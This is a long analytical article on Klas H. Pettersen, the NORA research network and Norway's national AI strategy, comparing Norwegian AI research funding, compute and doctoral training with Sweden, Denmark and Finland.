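# Klas H. Pettersen on Norway's national AI strategy and its revisions

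## Pettersen, NORA and the 2020 strategy

Klas H. Pettersen is a Norwegian physicist and neuroscientist who led the Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Research Consortium (NORA), a network of universities, university colleges and research institutes, from 2019 until the summer of 2025. In January 2020, the Norwegian government published the country's first National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence. It promised at least NOK 1 billion for research (the "AI billion") in 2023 and published a broader digitalisation strategy in 2024. Pettersen has made few public comments on these policies, and most of them compare Norway with its Nordic neighbours.

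### From physics to NORA

Pettersen earned a master's degree in physics at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim in 2000 and worked briefly as a consultant. He then moved into computational neuroscience, which uses mathematics and simulation to study how nerve cells and brain tissue behave. He finished his doctorate at the Norwegian University of Life Sciences in 2007 and stayed on as a researcher until 2013. According to Norway Summit's speaker biography, *Klas Pettersen*, he worked at the University of Oslo's Faculty of Medicine from 2014 to 2019, where he applied methods from physics, informatics and AI to brain processes and brain disease.

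He was director of NORA by June 2019, when the programme for a seminar in Bergen, University of Bergen's *The role of UiB in NORA* (2019), listed him as presenting the network. In April 2025 Simula (2025), a Norwegian research group, announced that he would take over its Oslo institute, Simula Metropolitan (SimulaMet), on 1 August. The move took him from NORA's secretariat to one of its founding members.

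### What NORA does, and what it wants

Six universities and Simula announced NORA in October 2018. The universities were Agder, Tromsø, OsloMet, Bergen, Oslo and the Norwegian University of Life Sciences. In Simula's *NORA*, the first board said NORA's purpose was to strengthen Norwegian research and education in AI, machine learning and robotics. The board planned to do this by arranging meetings between researchers, building joint projects, helping start-ups and preparing members to compete for EU research money. About a year later the partners, by then nine, adopted their own common AI strategy.

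Edvardsen (2021) listed twelve NORA partners in June 2021. By October 2023 there were sixteen, which Pettersen's lecture slides *Status of AI in the Nordic Countries* (2023) break down into eight universities, three university colleges and five research institutes. NTNU is missing from the membership lists of 2018, 2020 and 2021, a large gap because NTNU and the University of Oslo together trained most of the country's master's graduates in AI. NORA therefore represented much, but not all, of the Norwegian field in its first years.

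Under its statutes, NORA is funded mainly by a yearly fee from each partner, scaled to the partner's size. NORA is not a separate legal entity. It falls under the University of Oslo, which employs the secretariat's staff, including the chief executive. To balance this, the statutes bar the university's representatives from chairing the board for as long as the arrangement lasts. NORA's highest authority is the annual meeting of the partners, which elects the board.

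The statutes also give NORA two roles that are somewhat in tension: serving as a resource for Norwegian authorities on AI questions, and working for a stronger research policy and a stronger national commitment to AI. Pettersen's duties, as listed on a University of Oslo staff page, included working with authorities and public funding agencies to develop the field. The authorities have welcomed the first role. Aasland (2026), in *Tale på NORA årskonferanse for 2026*, speaking as minister for research and higher education, called NORA "a go-to for the government". Pettersen also sat on the 13-member expert group that wrote the Research Council of Norway's *1. notat fra rådgivende ekspertgruppe for KI-satsingen*, which advised the state's main research funding agency on the AI billion.

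But the second role makes him an interested party whenever he asks for research money, because the institutions that paid NORA's fees are the ones that would apply for the grants. A research school that carries NORA's name, NORA-HS, also appears in the Research Council of Norway's *The Artificial Intelligence Initiative*. His interest continued after he changed jobs, since the Research Council lists SimulaMet among the research partners of the Center for AI & Creativity, one of its new AI centres. He may still be right that more funding is needed, and the head of a research network may well know better than anyone where money is short. But his figures need checking against sources with no stake in the answer, and a call for more money from NORA's chief executive is weak evidence by itself, because making that call was part of the job.

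### What the government promised in 2020

The Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation published its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* under Nikolai Astrup, then minister of digitalisation. It covers the civilian sector, both public and private, but not defence. The ministry set no period for the strategy, saying the technology was changing too fast, and wrote only that it would need adjustment and evaluation "at appropriate intervals". This makes the strategy awkward to judge, since most of its promises have no deadline.

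In its *Introduction and summary*, the Norwegian Government promised to invest in AI where Norway had "distinct advantages", and named five fields: health, seas and oceans, public administration, energy, and mobility. It reasoned that a small country cannot reach a high international standard in all of AI, so it should be good enough to use what others invent and try to lead where it already has strong industry, good public registers and a population used to digital services.

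The list of five fields varies slightly within the Norwegian Government's strategy. The research chapter, *Developing and leveraging AI*, ties AI research to the priorities of an existing long-term research plan, which include the environment and civil protection instead of mobility. A passage on business adds oil and gas. Neither the summary nor the research chapter gives any of the five fields a budget. Pettersen's 2023 slides reproduce the five fields without comment.

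The strategy has 51 measures under its broad aims. The government listed them in *Status tiltak fra KI-strategi 2020 (per september 2024)*, which Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, published in 2024. As worded there, none of the measures includes a sum of money or a deadline, and five begin with the verb "consider". The government marked 31 as followed up, 18 as under way, one as stopped and one as not begun. Those labels are generous, since "followed up" covers a programme linking start-ups with public agencies that opened in 2021 and closed in 2023. It also covers a promise to *continue* a cooperation on clear legal language with the University of Oslo, although the agreement behind it ended on 1 January 2024.

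The government wanted to fund strong AI research groups through the Research Council's existing centre schemes, which support selected groups over the long term. It cited two such centres already working on big data and data analysis, and promised no new centre for AI. Most of the money cited in the strategy's research chapter had already been awarded. Between 2015 and 2019, the Research Council gave about NOK 1.3 billion to AI, robotics and information management, and the yearly amount rose from roughly NOK 150 million to 400 million. The strategy gave no figure for new funding.

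The strategy's firmest commitment was to complete the "Technology Initiative", a plan from an earlier white paper to raise research appropriations. It also included a promise to strengthen basic ICT research, with no amount specified. When the government reported on this promise in 2024, it cited the AI billion as evidence, although that funding came three years after the strategy.

One measure especially relevant to Pettersen's later comparisons was the government's promise to "take an initiative" to get companies and researchers working together. The model was the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP), a Swedish programme funded by a private foundation. According to the research chapter, WASP had a budget of SEK 3 billion up to and including 2026, with at least 400 new doctoral candidates. The Norwegian example beside it was a donation of about NOK 50 million from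 the telecoms company Telenor to an AI lab at NTNU. By September 2024 the government counted the WASP measure as followed up. It cited an April 2024 strategy for getting businesses to invest more in research and development, which, whatever its merits, is a weak response to a promise of cooperation.

The summary's one general assurance about the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models is that Norway would secure "sufficient computing power" from national and international supercomputing resources. The status list has seven measures under networks and computing power. Four concern mobile data, broadband, 5G and a white paper on electronic communications. The other three were to set up a marketplace for cloud services, revise the national data centre strategy, and consider staying in EuroHPC, the European partnership for building shared supercomputers. Norway did stay in EuroHPC,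 and the marketplace is running. But the measures give no number of processors, sum of money or other amount against which to test "sufficient".

On education, the strategy reported that extra state funding since 2015 had already made room for almost 1,600 more ICT students a year. Universities and colleges planned more than 350 new places in AI, robotics and data science from 2020, compared with 2017. The government's own measure for the future was to "set clear expectations" that institutions would match their AI courses to the labour market. It could do little more without earmarking money for places, because Norwegian universities decide their own programmes.

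The strategy also revealed that official statistics could not show how many people were studying AI. The ministry asked the institutions for their own counts, and they reported more than 400 master's graduates a year with a clear AI profile, though each may have defined that profile differently. The government promised a better knowledge base, but in September 2024 it was still waiting for a committee report due at the end of 2025. The clearest dated promise was a small one, to provide a Norwegian version of *Elements of AI*, a free Finnish online course for the general public, in 2020. NTNU now offers the Norwegian version.

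The strategy's research chapter describes two bodies that were already trying to bring Norwegian AI researchers together. One is NORA, which has a short fact box. The other is a national network that the Research Council set up in spring 2019 to promote Norwegian interests in EU research planning, gather researchers' views and advise the council on its priorities. Its purpose overlaps considerably with NORA's, and the chapter does not specify how the two should divide the work. None of the 51 measures gives NORA a task or any money. The government promised forums for sharing good practice between public agencies and for cooperation between the consumer, competition and data protection authorities, but these do not organise research.

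### What the University of Oslo had asked for

Some of these gaps were known beforehand. On 31 March 2019, the day before Astrup visited the opening of NORA in Oslo, the University of Oslo's Faculty of Mathematics and Natural Sciences sent him a six-page note, *Første innspill til strategien for kunstig intelligens* (2019). The vice-dean, Kristin Vinje, signed it. The note gives the university's views, and Pettersen's later employment there as head of NORA is no reason to attribute them to him.

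The faculty argued first that too few researchers were working on AI methods to follow up all the opportunities and new initiatives, and that research groups needed a certain size to keep up quality and attract people from abroad. It asked for more money for research on AI and machine learning, including their applications, and for money for study places to meet what it called enormous demand. It also argued that students should learn the mathematics, statistics and informatics behind the methods, not just how to run finished software.

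In its note, the faculty said Norway had an acute shortage of GPUs, the main chips used to train AI models. It urged the state to build national computing facilities suited to machine learning instead of relying on cloud services from Google and Amazon. The faculty said Finland's next research cluster was to have 320 modern GPUs, more than its Norwegian counterpart.

The faculty was also an interested party, and its requests were what one would expect from a university. Still, its claim of a GPU shortage could be checked, and the strategy's general assurance about computing power did not address it. The government responded more concretely to another of the faculty's requests. In its note, the faculty warned that Norway, as a small language community, would itself have to provide the Norwegian data that language technology needs. The strategy included measures to make publicly produced text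 available for that purpose, and the government later wrote them into its instructions to public agencies.

### A judgement from October 2023

*Neste steg for kunstig intelligens* (2023), published by the Conservative Party (Høyre) in October 2023, called the 2020 document the first and so far only AI strategy from a Norwegian government. It argued that the technology had moved so far since then, above all in the past year, that there was a great need for more policy. It also noted criticism that the strategy's definition of AI was too broad. The party had appointed an expert panel, which did not include Pettersen and gave its advice in the first week of that month. Paul Chaffey, a former state secretary, led the panel of 17, which included four members of parliament and drew on research, the technology industry, other business and the public sector.

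The party had closer ties to the strategy, since a Conservative-led government had written it and one of the four parliamentarians, Linda Hofstad Helleland, was a former digitalisation minister. By 2023 the party was in opposition, so it had a reason to stress that its successors had produced no AI strategy of their own. The report builds on the panel's advice but includes a caveat that its proposals do not necessarily match the views of every panel member, so they count as the party's.

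Public administration was one of the strategy's five priority fields, but according to the report, in 2023 only 0.4 per cent of public bodies said they used AI to a large extent in their tasks and services.

### Pettersen's own words, 2019–2021

No comment by Pettersen on the strategy has been found from these years. His one published statement from the period is about a grant the Research Council gave NORA in May 2020 for an annual symposium for young Nordic AI researchers over five years. In the University of Oslo's *NORA receives funding from Research Council of Norway* (2020), he welcomed the grant as a step towards making NORA an internationally known network.

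## Pettersen's comparisons of Norway with its Nordic neighbours, 2022–2023

Pettersen began 2022 by talking about cooperation with the other Nordic countries, and by July he was also comparing their budgets with Norway's. In *Building AI partnerships in the Nordic countries*, the abstract for a keynote on 24 January, Pettersen (2022) wrote that NORA was increasingly pursuing its mission through Nordic partnerships. His examples were a conference for young researchers that NORA had hosted in November 2021 and a new open journal, *Nordic Machine Intelligence*. The abstract does not mention government policy. Before its June conference in Stavanger, Norway Summit quoted him calling AI "the most important technology of our time".

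Pettersen does not assess the government's AI policy in any known interview or article from January 2022 to August 2023, so the evidence for his view in those months comes mostly from a summer greeting.

### The message of July 2022

On 5 July 2022, Pettersen told NORA's readers in *Summer Time and the Living is Easy* that the field was heading into an "AI summer", with companies, governments and research councils spending more than ever. He gave Sweden and Denmark as examples. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation was adding SEK 725 million to WASP, bringing its donations to SEK 4.9 billion. Denmark had launched the Pioneer Centre for AI with DKK 352.4 million from the Danish National Research Foundation and several private foundations. Norway, he wrote, had "not seen investments similar to our Scandinavian neighbours".

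Pettersen made that remark in a subordinate clause, and he went on to say in the same sentence that things were moving in Norway too. He was complaining mildly about a lack of investment, without saying who should have invested. He did not mention the 2020 strategy or any minister, so the remark does not amount to a verdict on the strategy.

The message appeared on NORA's website, but the available copy is a repost on a blog, which gives NORA's address and the original time stamp. The Swedish and Danish figures in the repost match those the funders and universities published, so there is little reason to doubt the text.

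Most of the message is good news, much of it about publicly funded projects. The Research Council of Norway had funded a national AI research school, run by NORA, which would offer doctoral students courses, internships and stays at leading groups abroad. The council was also supporting the Norwegian AI Cloud, in which NORA would take part. The EU was to fund Nemonoor, a European Digital Innovation Hub led by Digital Norway. Its task was to make algorithms and expertise from universities and institutes more available to public agencies and smaller companies.

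The cloud matters most for the comparison with other countries, because the University of Oslo's science faculty had warned of a GPU shortage in 2019. NorwAI (2021), an AI research centre at NTNU, said the cloud would give researchers compute on demand, so that each group would not have to buy machine-learning hardware that often sits idle. According to the University of Bergen's *News and events* (2022), it would be the most powerful AI infrastructure in Norway, but this claim does not show how the cloud would compare with machines in Sweden or Finland.

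Pettersen also listed agreements with the US Department of Energy and its national laboratories, Britain's Alan Turing Institute and a German data science academy, HIDA. *Nordic Machine Intelligence* had just gained recognition in the Norwegian publication system, so universities would get credit for articles in it.

He was proudest, though, that Norwegian researchers had come together through NORA. Building a national AI ecosystem, he wrote, was "mostly about building a community", more than about competence, data, algorithms or infrastructure. He cited the 120 researchers who had attended NORA's annual conference in Stavanger that June. He may well be right, but of the things he listed, community is also the one that a network funded by membership fees can most easily provide by itself. NORA was involved in nearly everything he praised, so he was partly reporting his own organisation's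 successes.

### Who paid in Sweden and Denmark

WASP (2022) reported the same SEK 725 million and SEK 4.9 billion in its own notice that May, and gave a total budget of SEK 6.2 billion up to 2031. The new donation included SEK 180 million for cybersecurity research and extended the programme by a year. When the foundation had previously extended the programme, WASP said in *Expansion of Sweden's largest research project* that the rest of the budget came mainly from five partner universities and industry. Some of the universities' share is probably public money, since most Swedish universities are state institutions, but most of WASP's funding comes from one family's foundation.

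Sweden's WASP programme had roughly doubled in size by the time Pettersen wrote, from the SEK 3 billion described in Norway's 2020 strategy. WASP (2023) reported 409 active doctoral students at the end of 2022, 100 of them in industry, and 34 assistant or associate professors recruited in AI. Only 72 doctoral students had graduated, against a target of 600 by 2031, so much of the benefit to Sweden was still to come.

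The Danish centre is much smaller than Sweden's WASP. The University of Copenhagen's *Leading American researcher and DKK 350 million will take Danish artificial intelligence* (2021) gives the value of the grant as €47 million, and the Danish National Research Foundation's *Agreement ready for Pioneer Center for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives its duration as 13 years, which works out to about €3.6 million a year. WASP, which Pettersen later put at €560 million, comes to about €35 million a year over its 16 years. Sweden has less than twice as many people as Denmark, so population explains only a small part of the gap.

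Denmark is still the more awkward comparison for a Norwegian government, because the Danish state helped bring the money together. The AI centre was the first in a wider programme of Pioneer Centers initiated by the Ministry of Higher Education and Science. According to the Danish National Research Foundation's *Agreement on Pioneer Centers initiative is in place*, parliament put in DKK 177 million, the state-backed foundation DKK 223 million and four private foundations DKK 600 million. If the AI centre followed the same split, about DKK 140 million of its grant was public.

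The comparison with Sweden mostly reflects a private donor's funding, while the one with Denmark also reflects public policy, because a fairly small sum from parliament became part of a DKK 1 billion programme. Norway has no private research funder on the scale of the Wallenberg or Novo Nordisk foundations, which limits what its government could have copied. But the 2020 strategy had promised an initiative modelled on WASP, and Pettersen's two examples show that little had come of that promise by mid-2022.

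Norway did have a large AI centre, NorwAI at NTNU, with a programme of five years, possibly eight, and partners such as the media group Schibsted and the bank DNB. Pettersen did not mention it in the message. He was right that Norway had nothing like WASP, but readers could have concluded that the country had no large AI centre.

### The slides of October 2023

Pettersen turned the comparison into a lecture, which he gave on 13 October 2023. One of his slides shows the national strategies and research networks of four countries side by side.

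| | Finland | Sweden | Denmark | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
| Priorities | Every sector, with energy, transport and wellbeing singled out | Research, skills, infrastructure, and putting AI to use | Farming, transport, health, and energy supply | Energy, the sea, health, mobility and public administration |
| Research network | Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) | WASP | Pioneer Centre for AI | NORA |

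Norway was the last of the four countries to publish a strategy, three years after Finland. Norway's priorities look much like Denmark's, except that they include the sea instead of farming and add public administration. Sweden focused on general conditions for AI rather than particular industries. Pettersen does not rate any of these choices in the slides.

The row of research networks is more telling because its four entries are different kinds of organisation. WASP pays for doctoral students and professors. The Pioneer Centre has its own grant and seven research groups, and FCAI is one of the Academy of Finland's flagship hubs for top-level research. NORA is a membership network that coordinates other people's research. Pettersen gave totals for WASP and the Pioneer Centre and named the donors. For NORA he showed the number of members, a research school and an innovation network for start-ups,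 but no comparable total. The text of the slides also leaves out the AI billion, which the government had announced the month before.

Later slides are about which path the Nordic region should take towards 2030. One, headed "A Nordic AI knowledge center for management of artificial intelligence", includes the question of how the region can use AI to become more competitive without compromising individual rights. The slide does not specify whose idea the centre was, who would pay for it, or what powers it would have.

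The last slides quote Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, from a US Senate hearing on 19 September 2023. LeCun argued that openly shared technology had sped up the development of the internet and mobile networks, and that industry should likewise build on an open base model. He added that not every model can or should be open, and that proprietary models have a role. Meta was releasing models openly at the time, so LeCun had a commercial interest in the argument. The argument appeals to small countries because their researchers and companies could adapt an open model without paying to train one from scratch.

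Pettersen probably chose the quotation because he found the argument important, and its place at the end of the lecture suggests some sympathy with it. But speakers also quote arguments to start a discussion or to disagree with them, and the slides do not include what he said aloud. The slides are good evidence of what he thought an audience should compare but weak evidence of his conclusions, so they are not enough to treat the knowledge centre or open base models as his stated policy.

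Pettersen's support for Nordic cooperation is better documented, because he stated it under his own name. In February 2025 NORA, WASP, FCAI, the Pioneer Centre and Iceland's CADIA signed a memorandum of understanding, partly to give politicians better expert advice on AI. Pettersen said in *National Academic AI Centers in the Nordics Formalize Collaboration* (Pioneer Centre for AI, 2025) that a more polarised world made it important to work with reliable partners who share one's values. *Norden sammen for bedre språkmodeller* (Teigland, 2026), written for the Language Council of Norway, reports that a Nordic-Baltic AI centre had recently opened, together with a Nordic network for language models. The centre resembles the knowledge centre on Pettersen's slide, but nothing connects the two.

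### Did Norway lag?

Timmermans (2022) expressed the same view two months before Pettersen's summer message. In *The State of Norwegian AI*, written for the Norwegian School of Economics, he said that Norway trailed its Nordic neighbours "on all indicators". He listed AI talent, specialised degrees, investment, start-ups and use by organisations, but gave no figures.

The fullest set of figures comes from IKT-Norge, the trade association for Norwegian technology companies, which published Nordic rankings with the consultancy NyAnalyse in May 2024 and May 2025. Each edition compares Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden on 27 indicators in five areas. The best country on each indicator gets four points and the worst gets one, and NyAnalyse adds up the points. *Kappløpet på kunstig intelligens i Norden* (2024) put Sweden first and Norway third, two points ahead of Denmark. *KI Kappløpet i Norden*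 (2025) put Finland first and Norway last. IKT-Norge does not appear to have published a 2026 edition.

| Norway's place among four | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Joint 1st | 3rd |
| Research and development | 3rd | Joint 3rd |
| Business | 4th | 4th |
| Public sector | 2nd | 2nd |
| Population (education and skills) | 4th | 4th |
| Overall | 3rd | 4th |

The fall from third to fourth is less significant than it seems. NyAnalyse carried over six of the 27 indicators unchanged, added a new one for supercomputers and adopted a much narrower definition of AI research, which cut Norway's five-year publication count from 24,254 to 3,028. Norway's average download speed rose from 102 to 140 megabits per second, but the country dropped from first to third on that indicator because Denmark and Sweden improved faster. The ranking also includes net electricity production, which depends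 more on rivers and power stations than on AI policy.

Scoring by rank also hides the size of the gaps between countries. In 2024 Norway had 141 more AI publications than Denmark and about 10,000 fewer than Sweden, but each gap counts for one point. Per head, Norway published the most of the four. IKT-Norge printed the per-head figures but scored the totals, arguing that countries win markets with their best people and not with averages. This is a reasonable view of a technology race, though scoring totals favours Sweden, which has nearly twice as many people as any of the others.

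One indicator, public spending on AI in 2023, seems to contradict Pettersen. Norway came first with USD 468 million, ahead of Finland with 216 million, Denmark with 131 million and Sweden with 57 million. The figures come from an index by the British company Tortoise, and they are hard to believe. The Norwegian sum is about NOK 5 billion, five times what the government promised over five years under the AI billion. The only explanation IKT-Norge could suggest was that Norway had many public AI projects, a large share of them in health. Even if the figure is right, it covers all public spending on AI, whereas Pettersen was writing about large, long-term commitments to research, for which the rankings have no indicator.

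Norway's weak results in business are harder to discount. The share of companies using at least one type of AI rose from 9.2 per cent in 2023 to 21 per cent in 2024, but Norway was last in both years, and Denmark's share rose from 15.2 to 28 per cent. Norway's patent results look even weaker, with 22 approved AI patents between 2017 and 2023, against 285 in Sweden and 257 in Finland, and it also came last per head. The skills figures are less reliable. One counts only 180 AI specialists in Norway, based on LinkedIn self-descriptions, and IKT-Norge itself warned that it might not be representative.

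Norway had six machines on the November 2024 list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, more than Finland or Denmark. But IKT-Norge noted that Norway's fastest ranked 156th, while Finland's LUMI was 8th and Denmark's Gefion 21st.

IKT-Norge has an interest in a poor result, since it represents companies that would gain from more spending on technology, and its 2024 edition ends with seven points for making Norway a leading AI nation. Both rankings came out after Pettersen's comparisons, so he cannot have based his claim on them, though they can be used to test it. They give clearer evidence of a general lag in companies' use of AI and in patents than of a lag in research.

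Timmermans accepted that more research funding was a natural response but thought it "far from enough", because Norway was poor at turning research into products. He wanted better incentives for academics to start companies, stronger technology transfer offices and closer work with industry and the other Nordic countries. Pettersen's message was compatible with some of this, since he welcomed Nemonoor for bringing research to smaller companies, but both of his examples of what Norway lacked were research programmes.

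## What the government did from 2023, and how far it meets his criticism

In 2022, Pettersen complained that Norway had seen no investment like those in Sweden and Denmark. The government's main answer was the AI billion, followed by measures on compute, doctoral training and coordination. Pettersen helped advise on how to spend the billion, but there is no known interview, article or speech in which he assesses it or any of the later measures, either as head of NORA or as director of SimulaMet. For now, any assessment of how well they meet his criticism has to come from others, although parliamentary hearings and submissions to ministries may contain his views.

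### The AI billion

*Frukostseminar om KI-satsinga med den rådgivande ekspertgruppa til Forskningsrådet* (Råd, 2023) presented the terms as at least NOK 1 billion over five years, from 2024 to 2028. The money was for research on how AI and other digital technologies affect society, on the technologies themselves, and on using them for innovation. The name "AI billion" was a little misleading, since *KI-milliarden* (Fahlvik, 2024) listed digital security, new sensors and quantum technology alongside AI.

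Irgens and Krogh complained about this lack of focus in *Hva vil egentlig regjeringen vil bruke KI-milliarden på*. They were a senior adviser and the rector at OsloMet, one of NORA's founding members. They also feared that the government would underestimate the costs and spend the money within the 2020 strategy, which they said had already failed. Pettersen is not known to have said anything nearly as harsh about the strategy, and nothing shows that he shared their view.

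The 13-member expert group on which Pettersen sat delivered its first memo to the Research Council of Norway on 15 November 2023. The group chose to read its mandate as covering only AI and the digital technologies that relate to AI or make it possible. It wrote that the billion alone would give limited possibilities for solving all the challenges. It hoped the money would set a direction and attract other public and private funding, so that by 2030 Norway would be a recognised force in selected fields in the Nordic region and Europe.

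This memo is the closest thing to a statement by Pettersen on the AI billion. It is a joint text, so nobody can tell which sentences were his, but he put his name to the view that NOK 1 billion would not be enough by itself. Several members of the group worked for institutions that could apply for the money, so the group was likely to want more research funding. Olav Lysne was at Simula, and Arnoldo Frigessi of the University of Oslo now leads one of the centres on the Research Council of Norway's list. Still, the group's claim was modest, given that the research needs it listed ranged from trust and discrimination to health care, energy use and the labour market.

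In February 2024 the board of the Research Council (Forskningsrådet) decided to spend most of the billion kroner on four to six centres, each lasting five years. Forskningsrådet's *Skal opprette forskningssentre for kunstig intelligens* (2024) gives the centres' budget as NOK 850 million, with the rest available for things like research schools and international cooperation. The board's chair, Gunnar Bovim, said the council was building on the expert group's advice, including to use the money in a way that would let it grow. So Pettersen's group had some influence on the design, although its first memo did not propose centres. The 2020 strategy had promised no new AI centre, and the plan for centres was the closest the government had come to the Danish model he had pointed to in 2022.

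Researchers submitted 122 outlines by the June 2024 deadline. According to Forskningsrådet's *Hard konkurranse om KI-milliarden* (2024), each centre would get between NOK 75 million and 200 million. Even at the lowest amount, funding all 122 would have cost more than NOK 9 billion. But the council published the outlines so that groups could find each other and merge before the final deadline in January 2025. The number of outlines is therefore better evidence of interest than of the chance of being funded.

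The government announced six centres in June 2025. A year later Aasland put their funding at NOK 1.3 billion. That averages about NOK 217 million per centre, above the maximum in the 2024 call. Either the council raised that maximum or the figure includes something besides the original grants. A maritime AI centre costing NOK 100 million was next in line, according to NTNU's *AI for Ocean and Health*.

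Simula hosts one of the six centres chosen in the competition, SURE-AI, which works on sustainable, risk-averse and ethical AI. It was the only research institute chosen as a host. SimulaMet is a partner in two others: AID, on decisions made with AI, and MishMash, on AI and creativity. Pettersen was then about to take over SimulaMet from Lysne, who commented for the institute.

In *Åpning av forskningssenteret SURE-AI*, Aasland (2025) told the centre's researchers that they would also become "an important policy adviser" for the government. Any comment Pettersen makes on the AI billion after August 2025 will therefore come from the head of an institute that benefits from it, in a group that both receives the money and advises those who distribute it.

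### The yearly sums compared

Pettersen is not known to have updated his Nordic comparison after 2023, so the calculation here is not his. In September 2026 Sigma2, the state-owned company that runs Norway's national supercomputers, gave NOK 220 million as the approximate equivalent of €20.4 million in *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026). At that rate, about NOK 10.8 per euro, the AI billion is worth about €93 million.

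The other two programmes already have published totals in euros. In his 2023 slides, Pettersen gave €560 million for WASP's budget of SEK 6.2 billion, which implies a rate of about SEK 11 per euro. The University of Copenhagen gave €47 million for the Pioneer Centre in 2021. The different conversion dates hardly matter for Denmark, whose currency is pegged to the euro, but the Swedish figure could be noticeably different at today's rate. The last column uses rounded populations of 5.6 million for Norway, 10.6 million for Sweden and 6 million for Denmark.

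| | Total | Years | Per year | Per inhabitant per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI billion, as promised in 2023 | €93 million | 5 | €19 million | €3.30 |
| Six Norwegian AI centres, 2026 figure | €121 million | 5 | €24 million | €4.30 |
| WASP | €560 million | 16 | €35 million | €3.30 |
| Pioneer Centre for AI | €47 million | 13 | €3.6 million | €0.60 |

Measured per year, the AI billion closed much of the gap Pettersen described. It provides a little over half as much as WASP and about five times as much as the Danish centre. Per inhabitant, it matches WASP, and the larger sum for the six centres exceeds WASP.

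The remaining difference is mostly in how long the funding lasts. Over its whole life, WASP provides about €53 per Swede, against €17 per Norwegian from the AI billion. Five years is enough to train roughly one generation of doctoral students. The expert group wanted the effects to last far longer, but the government guaranteed no money after the five years in either its 2023 promise or its 2024 decision on centres.

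The rows are not fully comparable. WASP's total includes contributions from universities and industry, while the Norwegian sums cover only state money, not anything the centres' partners contribute. WASP also covers autonomous systems and software, and the Norwegian centres cover a good deal of social science and humanities.

A bigger problem is that none of these programmes covers all of a country's spending on AI research. According to Fahlvik, the Research Council of Norway's yearly funding for AI rose from NOK 200 million to 700 million between 2019 and 2023, before the AI billion had paid for anything. The Council expected more than 600 active AI projects to use NOK 1 billion in 2025 alone, although this count includes projects with EU funding. The AI billion provides an average of NOK 200 million a year, a fifth of that amount.

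These figures complicate Pettersen's remark in July 2022 that Norway had not seen investments like its neighbours', because the Norwegian state was then more than tripling its yearly support for AI research. Some of the growth may be a matter of labelling, since more and more ordinary projects use machine learning. The totals also depend heavily on definitions. The 2020 strategy gave a figure of about NOK 400 million for 2019, twice Fahlvik's, but it also counted robotics and information management. Pettersen's remark holds up best as a point about big, long-term programmes with a single budget, and is doubtful as a claim about all public money for AI research, for which he offered no figures.

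The government could not supply an equivalent of the Wallenberg foundation either. Forskningsrådet's *Norges forskningsråds årsrapport 2025* does mention a later private contribution, a NOK 2 billion fund for basic research from the Veritas foundation. The fund is large by Norwegian standards, but nothing indicates that the foundation reserved it for AI.

### Compute

The 2020 strategy promised "sufficient computing power" without giving an amount. In 2024 the Ministry of Education and Research asked the Research Council (Forskningsrådet) how much Norway needed. The council concluded in *Behov for tungregnekraft for forskning og kunstig intelligens* that capacity did not cover even known needs. It expected the need for GPUs to grow by 40 to 50 per cent a year, though it was unsure of this, and the need for ordinary processors by 12 to 15 per cent. It also found that the other Nordic countries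 were well ahead of Norway, both in their own machines and in what they paid into shared European ones.

So the state's own research agency made the same kind of comparison as Pettersen, but about compute, which he had not complained about. His 2022 message had listed the Norwegian AI Cloud among the good news. In its memo, the expert group treated compute as outside its mandate and added only that some of the research would need such infrastructure to have its full effect.

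The council first recommended at least NOK 2.6 billion over five years, then raised this to NOK 3.4 billion in January 2025. Forskningsrådet's *Slik bør Norge investere 3,4 milliarder til infrastruktur for tungregning* (2025) explains that the second study added research and development for public administration. The council also recommended a single supplier, built up from Sigma2, for research and central parts of the public sector. Sigma2 had helped with the demand data, and it had an interest in both the size of the figure and the choice of supplier.

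Norway's new supercomputer, Olivia, provides better evidence because it does not rest on a forecast. Aasland opened it on 17 June 2025. Sigma2's *A New Era for Research and Artificial Intelligence in Norway* (2025) gives its cost as NOK 225 million and its size as 304 GPUs, with room for 224 more. Six years earlier, the University of Oslo's science faculty had envied Finland's planned cluster of 320 GPUs, although a GPU from 2025 can do far more than one from 2019. At the opening, Aasland said that the six new AI centres were now getting the infrastructure they needed. Olivia was already running at full capacity by mid-October, according to Sigma2's *Government Secures Norway's Short-Term Computing Needs* (2025), and SURE-AI had not yet held its official opening.

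Funding has come in smaller amounts than the council advised. In 2024 Sigma2 received a grant of NOK 200 million, partly for a successor to an older supercomputer. Its chief executive, Gunnar Bøe, welcomed the grant but said in Sigma2's *Significant funding to strengthen Norway's position in AI and research* that it was "far from covering" researchers' real needs. In October 2025 the government proposed NOK 380 million over two years. It also gives Sigma2 a basic grant of NOK 50 million a year and NOK 20.7 million a year for work on Norwegian and Sami language models. The total is about NOK 260 million a year, a little under 40 per cent of the council's recommendation, which works out at NOK 680 million a year.

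Norway is also buying into LUMI-AI, a European supercomputer under construction in Finland. It pays €20.4 million, about what Olivia cost, for just over 3 per cent of the machine. Sigma2 expects that share to provide more computing power than the whole of Olivia. Even if this payment came on top of the other funding, the yearly total would be only a little over half of what the council recommended. LUMI-AI is due to start in the second half of 2027. Until then, Norwegian researchers have to manage with Olivia, which filled up in its first months.

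The AI Factory opened in November 2025. Sigma2's *KI-fabrikken* (2025) describes it as a service that gives companies and public agencies access to Olivia and to people who know how to use it. The Research Council and the EU fund the factory. Its purpose is close to that of Nemonoor, the innovation hub Pettersen welcomed in 2022. But the factory adds little new capacity, and it brings more users to Olivia, which is already full.

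### Talent

Norway's measures for training researchers are small next to Sweden's. The Research Council of Norway reports that by 2025 the AI billion had funded 25 industrial PhD projects and five in the public sector, at a cost of NOK 62 million. In an industrial PhD, a company employee takes a doctorate on a subject relevant to the company. Sweden's WASP programme already had 409 doctoral students at the end of 2022, 100 of them in industry.

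In addition to those 30 projects, the six centres will train doctoral students, and ordinary university positions continue as before. Norway also has two national research schools with NORA's name, the AI school that Pettersen welcomed in 2022 and a newer one on how AI affects the humanities and society. Neither school creates doctoral positions, whereas WASP spends much of its money on them.

The AI billion also pays for some international cooperation. The Research Council set aside NOK 15 million for a Nordic call on responsible use of AI and NOK 1 million for a pilot project with South Korea. Pettersen has consistently argued for Nordic cooperation, and the Nordic call matches this, but it is less than 2 per cent of the billion.

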